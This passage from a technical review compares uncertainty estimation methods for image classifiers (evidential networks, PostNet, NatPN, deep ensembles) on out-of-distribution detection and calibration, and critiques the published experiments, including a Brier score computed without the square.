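In practice, Carlotti and colleagues rescale the log-density before exponentiating it, by subtracting the training set's mean log-density and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the density could round to zero on a computer, because log-densities in high dimensions can fall below −1,000. After rescaling, a training image of average log-density has evidence equal to $n$, which is 40,000 for their CIFAR-10 models, and an image ten standard deviations below average has evidence of 1.8. The rescaled quantity no longer integrates to one, so the proof does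 not strictly apply to the model they tested.

In their sensitivity test, they multiplied the evidence by factors from 0.1 to 10. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed at 0.963 for house numbers and 0.901 for CIFAR-100. The squared distance between the predictions on CIFAR-100 images and equal class probabilities rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The density's ranking of images is therefore stable, but the model's confidence on an unfamiliar image depends on an arbitrary constant.

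### Whether PostNet escapes

Shen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can output any concentrations. PostNet is more constrained because each class's pseudo-counts integrate over the latent space to the number of training images in that class. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget, but it limits the evidence only when the latent scale is fixed, and the encoder can change that scale during joint training.

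Halving all distances in a six-dimensional latent space multiplies every density by 64. With ten classes, a familiar image with a pseudo-count of 100 has a vacuity of 0.09, and an unfamiliar one with a pseudo-count of 1 has a vacuity of 0.91. Halving the distances raises their pseudo-counts to 6,400 and 64 and lowers their vacuities to 0.002 and 0.14. The ranking is unchanged, but a user who reads vacuity as a share of ignorance would now think the training data cover the unfamiliar image well.

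The loss rewards the encoder for packing each class into a smaller volume until the pseudo-counts reach their target. With PostNet's entropy weight of $10^{-5}$, the target for an unambiguous image is 100,000. For a class of 5,000 images, that requires a density of 20, which a normalized density can maintain over a volume of at most 0.05, the volume of a six-dimensional ball with a radius of 0.46. PostNet can therefore reach the same target as EDL despite the density's normalization, provided the encoder packs each class into a small enough ball.

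This calculation also shows how PostNet's uncertainty could fail to reflect the amount of training data. With only 500 images per class, the density has to be 200 instead of 20, and the radius of the ball falls from 0.46 to 0.31, so a modest contraction compensates for losing nine tenths of the training set. Real encoders and flows may not reach this optimum, but the calculation is consistent with the nearly constant uncertainty that Shen and colleagues measured.

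Batch normalization after the encoder removes the simplest form of the problem. It rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1, which cancels a uniform contraction of the whole latent space. This protection disappears if the layer includes the usual trainable scale factor. The layer also matters for training. In one ablation using measurements from electric motors, Charpentier and colleagues trained the flows separately on top of an already trained encoder, and accuracy was 98.4% with batch normalization and 15.1% without it.

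Even with batch normalization, the encoder can still contract each class. The variance of a feature is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between class centres. Suppose these are 0.25 and 0.75. If the encoder halves the distances within each class, the variance within classes falls to 0.0625. If it also moves the centres about 12% further apart, the variance between them rises to 0.9375. The total is still 1, so batch normalization changes nothing, but the density inside each class is 64 times higher.

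Tight clusters can help detection because they leave more empty space, and an unfamiliar image that lands there gets almost no evidence. Detection suffers from feature collapse, in which the encoder places unfamiliar images inside the clusters. Shen and colleagues trained a PostNet with a two-dimensional latent space and plotted that space. The flow assigned high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the unfamiliar images landed in the same regions as the familiar ones. Two dimensions leave less room than the usual six, so the plot may show more overlap than a normal PostNet would have.

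Their other comparisons also suggest that the uncertainty estimates depend on the encoder. When the inputs were points in a plane, PostNet and NatPN marked the regions without data as uncertain, but Belief Matching, which has no density estimate, did not. On image datasets, the two density-based methods had no clear advantage over Belief Matching.

Training the two stages separately removes the incentive to contract to increase the evidence, but Charpentier's ablations had mixed results. On the motor data, the area under the precision-recall curve for OOD detection was 0.887 with joint training and 0.718 with separately trained flows. On a small dataset of image regions, separate training was slightly better, at 0.999 against 0.981. Neither dataset uses images as input, so a different method could do better on photographs.

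### Whether low density means unfamiliar

Even a perfect density estimate would leave a problem, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. If a feature $z$ follows a standard normal distribution on familiar images, an image with $z = 5$ has a density about 270,000 times lower than one with $z = 0$. Now suppose we replace $z$ by $u = \Phi(z)$, its rank among familiar values, scaled from 0 to 1. The change is invertible, so it loses no information, but $u$ is uniformly distributed and both images now have a density of 1. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of NatPN, citing a 2020 paper by Le Lan and Dinh. They rely on training to produce suitable features.

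High dimensions add another complication. In a standard Gaussian with 640 dimensions, almost all samples lie at a distance of about 25 from the centre, even though the density at the centre is about $e^{320}$ times higher. An image whose features landed at the centre would be unlike all the training images and would still get the highest possible density.

The same effect can give simple images high densities. Consider a crude image model in which each of the 3,072 pixel values equals the previous one plus Gaussian noise. For a typical image from this model, the differences between neighbouring values lower the log-density by about 1,536. A uniformly grey image has no such differences, so the model gives it a far higher density than any picture it would actually produce. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that flows trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave higher densities to images of house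 numbers than to the training photographs. The house-number images are smoother and less varied.

A trained encoder could weaken this bias, because it discards much of the pixel detail that makes smooth images probable, or preserve it, because a plain image may activate few features and land near the centre of a familiar cluster. The CIFAR-10 results of Carlotti and colleagues are encouraging. Gaussians fitted to the network's features separated house numbers from CIFAR-10, a pair of datasets on which pixel flows fail, with an AUROC of 0.969. In a related run, random noise with twice the standard deviation of the training log-densities lowered the AUROC only from 0.963 to 0.951, so most house numbers must have had log-densities far below the familiar range.

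Their success with pixel densities on MNIST is weaker evidence against the bias. The flow separated digits almost perfectly from K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. But the characters tend to be more complex than the digits, which are mostly black background with a few strokes, so a bias toward simple images would help in this case. A fair test has to include unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training data.

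These results support using feature density to rank images, provided the encoder separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but they don't support treating the density as a count of observations.

### The Bayesian defence of evidential learning

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends evidential methods by giving them a Bayesian derivation. It starts from a Bayesian update that counts each label as $\tau$ observations instead of one. The network learns to predict the result of this update from the image, and minimizing the divergence between the prediction and that result gives the usual loss. Shen's paper uses the same construction, with $\nu$ in place of $\tau$, but draws the opposite conclusion.

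The defence depends on splitting uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty concerns the label given the class probabilities. Distributional uncertainty concerns the class probabilities given the image and one set of network weights. Epistemic uncertainty, in this narrower sense, concerns the weights themselves. EDL uses a single set of weights, so it cannot represent the third part, and Liu and colleagues argue that vacuity measures the second. For a large total concentration $\alpha_0$, they show that the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is approximately

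$$\frac{K-1}{2\alpha_0}.$$

The approximation works well for the three-sided dice. It gives 0.167 for Dir(2,2,2), whose exact value is 0.149, and 0.002 for Dir(200,200,200), which matches the exact value to three decimals. Vacuity is also proportional to $1/\alpha_0$, so the two scores rise and fall together.

Liu and colleagues confirm this agreement on clean and corrupted images, where vacuity, mutual information and variance follow similar curves. This is a limited test, because all three scores are computed from the same Dirichlet distribution, with formulas that already make them move together. Disagreement among the separate networks of an ensemble followed a different trend on the corrupted images. Liu and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the ensemble measures uncertainty about the weights, but it could equally mean that vacuity misses something the ensemble detects.

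Their method, GEDL, also varies two settings that were previously fixed. The prior strength starts at $K$ when there is no evidence and falls towards a chosen constant as evidence accumulates. The factor $\tau$ follows a schedule based on the concentrations from earlier epochs. Neither depends on how many training images lie near an input. Liu and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty does not fall to zero even with infinite data. Their derivation therefore names vacuity more clearly and places it within Bayesian theory, but it does not overturn the main result of Shen and colleagues.

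### What an ensemble adds, and what it assumes

Shen and colleagues attribute EDL's failure to its use of a single set of weights. Training with random starting weights or random samples of the data produces a distribution over networks, and the spread of their predictions has a meaning that doesn't depend on $\nu$. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread. This brings the target closer to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which also comes from varying the training data. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the Dirichlet network's uncertainty fell as the training set grew.

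This argument also assumes that, as the data grows, the networks come to agree on familiar images while continuing to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues state this assumption, but the ordinary training loss does not enforce it, because the loss has no term for unfamiliar images. Networks with the same architecture and similar data may therefore extrapolate in the same way, in which case a single network that copies the ensemble will also copy their shared mistake.

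A finite ensemble is also a coarse sample, so the disagreement among its $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.61 for five members. Even if each of the five were certain of a different class, the total uncertainty would be less than the 2.30 that represents complete ignorance about ten classes.

Density-based methods have a better guarantee than ensembles far from the training data. Under mild conditions, NatPN's prediction returns to the prior there, whereas the members of a ReLU ensemble can all become nearly certain of the same class. But within the range of valid pixel values, neither method has been proven to recognize that an image is unfamiliar.

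## Experiments by the developers of posterior networks

Theory does not establish how well feature density separates familiar from unfamiliar images in practice. The group at the Technical University of Munich that developed PostNet and NatPN compared both with deep ensembles. In 2023 it published a further study of design choices in posterior networks. In these experiments, the ensembles always classified colour photographs more accurately than a single posterior network. The results for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depended on the uncertainty score and on which unfamiliar images were used.

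### The 2020 tests

Charpentier and colleagues pooled each dataset and divided it at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They did this five times and averaged the results, to avoid tuning their model to one split. For CIFAR-10, each split leaves 36,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000.

PostNet's developers chose an ensemble of ten members after trying 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each member had the same architecture as PostNet's encoder, which was either a small convolutional network or the much larger VGG16. For VGG16, they compared PostNet with the ensemble on the classic CIFAR-10 split, which has more training images.

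The unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. As an extreme case, the researchers also tested the networks on the same images with pixel values from 0 to 255, instead of the 0 to 1 range used in training.

The developers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with familiar images as the positives, and multiplied all scores by 100. Random guessing scores 31.6 on the random splits, which have 12,000 familiar test images, and 27.8 on the classic split. The lowest possible score on the random splits is 17.8, which a detector gets if it ranks every house number as more familiar than every photograph.

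For both models, the aleatoric score was the highest mean class probability. The epistemic score for PostNet was $\alpha_0$. For the ensemble, it was the variance across members of the predicted class's probability, inverted so that closer agreement indicated a more familiar input.

| CIFAR-10 result | Small network, ensemble | Small network, PostNet | VGG16, ensemble | VGG16, PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
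| Accuracy (%) | 81.2 | 76.5 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Brier score as published (lower is better) | 38.9 | 37.4 | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| House numbers, top probability | 77.8 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| House numbers, epistemic score | 55.2 | 72.8 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Unscaled house numbers, top probability | 63.2 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 87.7 |
| Unscaled house numbers, epistemic score | 90.0 | 100.0 | 24.4 | 92.1 |

The ensemble was more accurate than PostNet by nearly five percentage points with small networks and by about one with VGG16. PostNet had the better Brier score in both cases, which would normally mean that its probabilities were better even though it made more mistakes.

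### The missing square in the Brier score

That conclusion doesn't hold, because the published formula averages the plain distance $\lVert \bar p - y\rVert$ between the predicted probabilities and the label, not its square. The published numbers confirm that the researchers computed the plain distance. In one ablation, a six-class model failed to learn and scored 91.29. For equal probabilities over six classes, the plain distance is $\sqrt{5/6} = 0.9129$, while the squared distance is 0.833.

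Without the square in the Brier score, forecasting the true probabilities no longer gives the best expected score. Suppose there are two classes with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The unsquared distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the probability given to the wrong class, so forecasting the true probabilities gives an expected score of $\sqrt{2}\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.59$. Giving the more likely class a probability of 1 lowers the expected score to $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and lower scores are better.

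The same effect is large enough to reverse the CIFAR-10 results. A certain prediction scores 0 if it is right and $\sqrt{2}$ if it is wrong, so a model that is always certain scores $\sqrt{2}$ times its error rate. Rounding all predictions to certainty would have given the small-network ensemble a score of 26.5 and PostNet 33.3. With VGG16, the scores would have been 12.2 and 14.1. The ensemble would have scored better in both comparisons, even though rounding makes probabilities less informative.

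Averaging ten networks makes predictions less confident, and the unsquared score penalizes lower confidence. PostNet's lead may therefore reflect more confident predictions rather than better ones. The NatPN paper's formula also lacks the square, so its Brier scores have the same problem.

### How the choice of score decides the winner

With small networks, PostNet beats the ensemble at detecting house numbers by 72.8 to 55.2 when both use their epistemic scores. But the ensemble reaches 77.8 when it uses its top probability instead, which beats both of PostNet's scores. With VGG16, the epistemic scores are nearly equal, and the ensemble's best score again beats PostNet's, by 80.1 to 76.0.

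Comparing epistemic scores is reasonable for testing whether a model can separate its lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the data. For OOD detection alone, a user can choose whichever score works best. Calling an ensemble's top probability "aleatoric" is also misleading, because that probability already reflects some of the members' disagreement.

The ensemble's variance score probably did badly with small networks because the members also disagreed about many familiar photographs, of which they misclassified nearly a fifth. The score rose from 55.2 to 75.1 with the more accurate VGG16 networks. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between total entropy and disagreement in an ensemble of stronger networks.

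PostNet's epistemic score with the small network is uncertain. The paper reports 72.8 in its main comparison but 57.7 in a comparison of encoders, where the network's accuracy is slightly higher, at 78.6%. The lower score would reduce PostNet's lead over the ensemble's variance score from 17.6 points to 2.5. In the comparison of encoders, higher accuracy didn't always mean better detection. A ResNet reached 87.9% accuracy and an epistemic score of 72.3, while VGG16 reached 84.9% and 77.7.

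On unscaled images, PostNet does clearly better. The VGG16 ensemble scores below chance, meaning it tends to assign these images less uncertainty than real photographs. This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which allows all members to become nearly certain of the same class far from the training data. In practice, though, checking the pixel range would catch every such image without an uncertainty estimate.

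The results on MNIST were closer. The ensemble and PostNet both classified about 99.3% of the digits correctly. On K-MNIST, the set of handwritten Japanese characters, the ensemble's best score was 97.1 and PostNet's was 95.8. On pictures of clothing, the best scores were 98.2 and 97.8. PostNet again had a perfect score on unscaled versions of both datasets, while the ensemble scored about 40.

### Ablations on tabular data

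PostNet's largest gains were on non-image data. The Sensorless Drive dataset contains current measurements from electric motors in 11 classes, and Charpentier and colleagues held out two of the classes as unfamiliar. The ensemble classified 99.4% of the familiar examples correctly and PostNet 98.0%, but PostNet's epistemic score for the held-out classes was 88.7, compared with 50.6 for the ensemble. The paper's claim that OOD detection improved by more than 30 points refers to this dataset.

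The researchers also tested which parts of PostNet matter, using the motor data and Segment, a small dataset of numerical descriptions of image regions. They removed the flow, replaced the Bayesian loss with ordinary cross-entropy, or trained the flow only after the encoder had been trained.

| Version of PostNet | Motor data, accuracy | Motor data, OOD | Segment, accuracy | Segment, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
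| Complete | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| No flow | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Flow trained afterwards, with batch normalization | 98.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Flow trained afterwards, without it | 15.1 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 58.4 |

The flow matters far more than the loss for OOD detection. Removing the flow lowered the OOD score by about 60 points on both datasets, while replacing the loss lowered it by 6 points on the motor data and 2 on Segment. This agrees with the theoretical findings that the Bayesian form of the loss contributes little to detection and that a normalized density helps when the inputs are simple. A flow trained afterwards failed almost completely without batch normalization.

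The number of flow layers and the latent dimension also had large effects. On the motor data, two-layer flows reached an OOD score of 98.0, nearly ten points more than the default six-layer flows, but accuracy fell to 96.1%. Scores stayed high with 6 and 10 latent dimensions and dropped with 32 on both tabular datasets and on MNIST.

### NatPN against ensembles

In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues compared single posterior networks with an ensemble of five. All models used an encoder with eight convolutional and three fully connected layers. They used the official test sets and averaged the results of five training runs. They also tested NatPE, an ensemble of five NatPNs that adds up the members' evidence.

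For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were house numbers and photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. In each pair, the first score uses the entropy of the mean prediction. The second uses the posterior network's evidence or the variance between the ensemble's members.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | House numbers | Celebrity faces | Time for 4,096 images |
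|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 90.0 | 88.1 / 85.7 | 78.8 / 77.6 | 362 ms |
| PostNet | 88.0 | 85.5 / 84.3 | 75.7 / 78.0 | 89 ms |
| NatPN | 87.9 | 85.2 / 81.7 | 78.0 / 81.6 | 76 ms |
| NatPE | 89.2 | 88.7 / 86.7 | 80.5 / 85.8 | 370 ms |

The ensemble beats both single posterior networks on accuracy, and on house numbers by every score. NatPN's best score for faces is 2.8 points higher than the ensemble's, which is within NatPN's error margin of 3.2 points. NatPN is therefore competitive with the ensemble on some unfamiliar images, and it takes about a fifth of the time.

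NatPE beats the ensemble on faces by seven points, well outside the error margins, and roughly ties with it on house numbers. The advantage on faces suggests that density provides information beyond the disagreement between networks. But NatPE needs five networks and takes as long as the ensemble, so it lacks the main practical benefit of a posterior network.

PostNet's earlier lead in epistemic scores also disappeared. Measured by AUPR, as in 2020, the ensemble's variance score reached 82.5 on house numbers, compared with 79.2 for PostNet's epistemic score. The ensemble had gone from 17.6 points behind to 3.3 points ahead, with half as many members. The encoders and training procedures also changed between the papers, so no single cause explains the reversal. Still, it shows that the comparison depends heavily on the networks used.

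On unscaled house numbers, the ensemble's entropy gave an AUROC of 40.5, while its variance gave 96.7, almost the same as NatPN's 97.4. The ensemble's members therefore disagreed about these images, even though their average prediction often looked confident. The VGG16 ensemble had failed on similar images by both scores, so ensembles don't reliably disagree far from the training data.

NatPN did better on small greyscale images. On MNIST, it matched the ensemble's accuracy of 99.5% and detected Japanese characters with an AUROC of 99.3, against 98.2 for the ensemble's better score. When the models were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, NatPN's evidence detected digits with an AUPR of 96.5, against 90.8 for the ensemble's variance. The ensemble was one percentage point more accurate on the clothing pictures, at 92.6%.

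### Tuning by the developers

NatPN's settings affect its detection of unfamiliar images much more than its accuracy. Charpentier and colleagues report results for 60 combinations of latent dimension, certainty budget and flow on CIFAR-10. Two of these models have almost the same accuracy, 88.0% and 87.9%, but their epistemic AUPR for detecting house numbers is 41.0 and 77.8. Comparing the two only on familiar images would give a developer no reason to choose the better detector.

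The paper's main results use the combination with 77.8. It has the highest epistemic scores of all 60 combinations for both house numbers and faces. If those scores influenced the choice, the published result is too optimistic, because a user doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images will appear. The ensemble has no flow or certainty budget to tune, so it had fewer chances to benefit in the same way.

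Charpentier and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because its animals and vehicles resemble those in CIFAR-10, and they questioned whether such images are really out-of-distribution (OOD). That definition is defensible, but it excludes the standard near-OOD test, and the remaining test images are easier to tell apart from the training data.

Tests by a method's developers can show that it works when tuned by someone who knows it well. Their ablations are also good evidence of what each part contributes, because all the versions come from the same code and the developers have little reason to favour one over another. Their comparisons with older methods are weaker evidence, because developers usually spend more effort on their own model and can choose the tests. Outsiders have less reason to favour one method, though they may tune an unfamiliar one badly.

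### Training the encoder and the flow

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) varied one design choice at a time in two single-pass methods, NatPN and DUE. DUE puts a Gaussian process on top of an encoder's features. The experiments show which design choices make these methods better or worse, but they don't include an ensemble for comparison.

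Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The unfamiliar data were house numbers, unscaled house numbers, celebrity faces, microscope images of tissue, and STL-10, another set of animal and vehicle photographs. The researchers first trained a ResNet-18 as an ordinary classifier. They then added NatPN's linear classifier and flow, and trained either the whole network or only the new parts. In some runs, they also reset the encoder's last layer to random weights before this second stage. The table gives the average AUROC over the five unfamiliar datasets.

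| Training of NatPN on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | OOD by entropy | OOD by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 71.1 | 75.2 | 63.9 |
| Together, after resetting the last layer | 71.6 | 75.4 | 69.0 |
| Frozen encoder | 72.0 | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Frozen encoder, except for a reset last layer | 71.8 | 74.6 | 61.9 |

Training the whole model together raised the evidence score by about ten points and barely affected the other results. In theory, joint training also lets the encoder inflate the evidence by contracting its features, but on these images the benefit for ranking was evidently larger than any harm. The study's abstract recommends "decoupling" the encoder from the rest of the model, which here means giving the two different learning rates rather than training them in separate stages. Using different learning rates improved both the Brier score and OOD detection by evidence.

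In every row, the entropy of the prediction detected unfamiliar images better than the evidence did, even though the flow's purpose is to provide that evidence. The averages make the evidence look stronger than it was, because all versions detected the unscaled images perfectly. Without that dataset, the average falls to 54.9 for joint training, which is close to guessing, and to 41.9 for a frozen encoder.

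The worst result was on faces, where joint training gave an AUROC of 28.9, so NatPN usually assigned more evidence to a celebrity photograph than to a CIFAR-100 test image. Faces aren't entirely new to the network, because CIFAR-100 includes several classes of people, but this overlap would more easily explain an AUROC near 50 than one as low as 28.9.

The type of flow also matters. The radial flows of the earlier papers gave an average evidence score of only 51.0 on CIFAR-100. A more flexible spline flow, which bends each coordinate with a learned curve, raised the score to 72.9 and left accuracy almost unchanged, so Charpentier and colleagues used spline flows in all their experiments on real images. Radial flows may have been sufficient for ten classes and a few latent dimensions, but they were too simple for 100 classes and 64 dimensions.

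### Stronger encoders and latent dimension

A better encoder helped more than most changes to the rest of the model. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet, NatPN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.3% with ResNet-18 to 84.2% with ResNet-50 and 88.4% with EfficientNetV2-S, a newer convolutional network. The average evidence score rose from 81.8 to 89.1 and 89.5 across the same three encoders. EfficientNetV2-S has fewer weights than ResNet-50, so size isn't the only factor. Swin-T, a transformer, had the highest average evidence score, at 90.2, but it was the only encoder with which NatPN didn't detect the unscaled images perfectly.

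Pretraining on more varied data accounts for much of this. With ResNet-50, pretraining on CIFAR-100 gave an average evidence score of 76.9, while pretraining on ImageNet gave 89.1. Adding strong noise to the CIFAR-100 pretraining images lowered the score to 73.5. ImageNet pretraining probably gives the encoder features that distinguish many more kinds of object. It also makes the test less strict, since the encoder was already trained on a wide range of photographs, and STL-10's images come from ImageNet.

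A larger latent space improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, especially for NatPN. The 2020 advice was to use no more dimensions than classes. In the NatPN paper's tests, 16 dimensions worked much better than 4, and the 2023 experiments used up to 128 by default. Too many dimensions caused numerical problems for the density estimate, most clearly on the tissue images, where OOD detection got worse. The encoder needs enough dimensions to represent useful features, but the flow has to fit a density in the same space, so the best size depends on how flexible the flow is.

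### Anti-collapse constraints and the prior

The study also tested two remedies for feature collapse. One was a bi-Lipschitz constraint, imposed through residual connections and spectral normalization. The other was an extra loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the input image from the model's features.

The bi-Lipschitz constraint prevented collapse on a two-dimensional problem designed to cause it, and residual connections alone achieved most of the effect. The constraint improved OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the gains weren't significant on CIFAR-100 or the tissue images. It also lowered accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar data. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of digits that appear in colour only at test time. An encoder that must preserve colour can detect the change more easily, but its classifications also become more sensitive to it. Reconstruction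 didn't prevent collapse even on the two-dimensional problem, and it helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR.

The prior had little effect. For NatPN, the researchers varied the weight of the entropy term and the number of pseudo-observations in the prior, and neither change consistently improved performance. For DUE, they tried five kernels, the functions that determine how quickly similarity falls with distance, and accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 71.9%. A very strong entropy term did reduce performance, especially when few training labels were wrong, because it then kept predictions uncertain without good reason.

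This robustness fits the theory, because the entropy weight mainly changes the overall scale of the evidence, which doesn't affect AUROC.

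## Calibration on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images

AUROC measures only how a model orders images, so squaring every confidence value would leave it unchanged. Some uses also depend on the values themselves. For example, if a hospital lets software report a scan without a radiologist whenever the software's confidence exceeds 95%, the number of errors that reach patients depends on how often those predictions are right.

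### Ranking and stated probabilities

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 familiar images correctly. Its confidence is 0.99 on those 80, 0.98 on its 20 mistakes and 0.97 on every unfamiliar image. The confidence perfectly separates right answers from mistakes and familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so both AUROCs are 1. But the classifier's mean confidence on familiar images is 0.988 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.19. A second classifier with the same accuracy has a confidence of 0.80 on every familiar and unfamiliar image. Its ECE on familiar images is 0, and both its AUROCs are 0.5.

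A developer can correct the first classifier's confidence values after training by using labelled images to measure how often predictions at each value are right. The second classifier gives every image the same value, so it can't be corrected.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

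The developer tries different temperatures on held-out labelled images and keeps the one that gives the highest log-likelihood. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Suppose a two-class network scores its predicted class 4 logits above the other class on each of 1,000 held-out images, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. If only 880 of the predictions are correct, a confidence of 88% maximizes the likelihood. That corresponds to a logit difference of $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, half the original, so the best temperature is about 2.

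Ashukha and colleagues warn that log-likelihoods are comparable only at each model's best temperature, and this applies to ensembles too. $T = 1$ tends to be closer to the best temperature for ensembles than for single networks, but it is still not optimal. In one ImageNet test, the researchers averaged an ensemble's predictions over several altered copies of each image. This lowered the log-likelihood at $T = 1$ but raised it at the best temperature, so a comparison without temperature scaling would have made a useful technique look harmful.

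Small datasets usually come without a separate set of images for fitting the temperature $T$, and taking some from the training set leaves a weaker model. Ashukha and colleagues instead randomly split the test set in half, fit $T$ on one half and evaluate on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results. Choosing $T$ by ECE would fail, because an infinite temperature makes all classes equally likely and minimizes ECE. They also tried a refined version of ECE that covers all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each bin, but its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins.

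Temperature scaling can't be applied directly to PostNet, which has no logits to divide. The closest counterpart is to multiply all its pseudo-counts by a constant, which a developer could also fit on held-out images.

### Dirichlet heads and ensembles on familiar images

ECE can be especially misleading for Dirichlet heads. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained an evidential network on CIFAR-100 twice. In one run, they introduced the KL penalty gradually, and the network learned normally, with an ECE of 0.075. In the other, they applied the penalty at full weight from the start. The evidence grew equally for all classes, to a total of about ten million, and accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance level. The collapsed network had an ECE of only 0.0025 because its confidence was also about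 1%.

One study compared six versions of evidential deep learning (EDL) on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with ten training runs for each version. It assessed calibration with reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, and with the rate of wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.8. On CIFAR-100, this rate was 5.3% for the best version and 18.2% for the worst, which used an exponential output. On a small set of skin-lesion images, however, the exponential version had the lowest rate. A calibration result for one evidential network is therefore weak evidence about Dirichlet heads in general.

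The same paper builds a Dirichlet distribution from an ensemble. For a class whose predicted probability has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the members, the Dirichlet variance formula gives

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - 1.$$

If the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the total concentration is 20. The method averages this estimate over the classes. When the networks agree closely, the standard deviation is small and the resulting distribution is sharp. With 50 networks, the method reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.56 on the skin images, compared with 0.72 for the exponential version of EDL and 1.71 for a version trained with expected cross-entropy. Its accuracy was also higher, at 79.7% compared with 75.2% and 76.1%.

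Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki then had each model abstain on its most uncertain cases, using a threshold chosen on separate images to keep errors at 10%. The ensemble classified 70% of the test cases with 89.9% accuracy, almost exactly the 90% target. The exponential version classified only 56%, with 91.4% accuracy. The ensemble had clearly better coverage, but it required 50 networks.

Carlotti and colleagues, who developed DIP-EDL (the method that multiplies separately estimated densities and class probabilities), tested both PostNet and an ensemble. They ran eight methods on CIFAR-10, four times each. One was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and averages the predictions of many passes, here 50. The team calculated the Brier score correctly, using the squared distance.

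EDL, dropout and the five ensemble members used the same WideResNet-28-10 design as DIP-EDL, but PostNet and three EDL variants used the encoders from their published code. The last column of the table is twice the error rate, which is the Brier score a model would get if it were certain of every answer.

| Method | Network | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Brier score with certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
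| Ensemble of five | WideResNet | 96.1 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | WideResNet | 95.3 | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| DIP-EDL | WideResNet | 95.0 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| R-EDL | Own | 89.6 | 0.174 | 0.209 |
| Re-EDL | Own | 89.4 | 0.174 | 0.212 |
| DAEDL | Own | 88.8 | 0.176 | 0.224 |
| PostNet | Own | 81.7 | 0.262 | 0.366 |
| EDL | WideResNet | 75.4 | 0.352 | 0.493 |

PostNet's Brier score is more than four times the ensemble's, mostly because PostNet misclassifies more images. Compared with giving every answer with full certainty, using the predicted probabilities lowers PostNet's Brier score by 28% and the ensemble's by 24%. A stronger encoder would probably narrow the gap, since PostNet's developers reached 88.0% accuracy in later tests.

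DIP-EDL scores only slightly better than answers given with complete certainty. Its density estimate seems to be the cause, because the same classifier's score improved from 0.098 to 0.083 without it. Some familiar images have unusual features and so receive a low density, which pulls their predictions towards equal probabilities even when the classifier is right. Carlotti and colleagues present DIP-EDL's score as the best among single-pass methods. It is the best of those in the table, but their own classifier scores better without the density estimate.

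### Corrupted images

A temperature fitted on clean images may be wrong for corrupted ones. Suppose fog lowers the two-class network's accuracy from 88% to 60%, but its logit lead only from 4 to 3. With $T = 2$, its confidence is still 82%, and matching the 60% accuracy would require a temperature of about 7.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) documented this problem in a large comparison of methods on shifted data. Corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well. Averaging helps because ensemble members tend to disagree more on damaged images, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction without refitting.

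A developer could instead fit the correction on deliberately damaged images. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier method that did this with several strengths of random noise. The method improved calibration under shift, but calibration on clean images was worse than with no correction.

PostNet's developers tested whether its evidence responds to image corruption without such fitting. For 15 types of corruption from CIFAR-10-C, they compared the average total concentration $\alpha_0$ at each severity with its value at the lowest severity. As severity increased, PostNet's $\alpha_0$ fell more than the confidence of the other methods tested, some of which stayed about as confident while their accuracy dropped.

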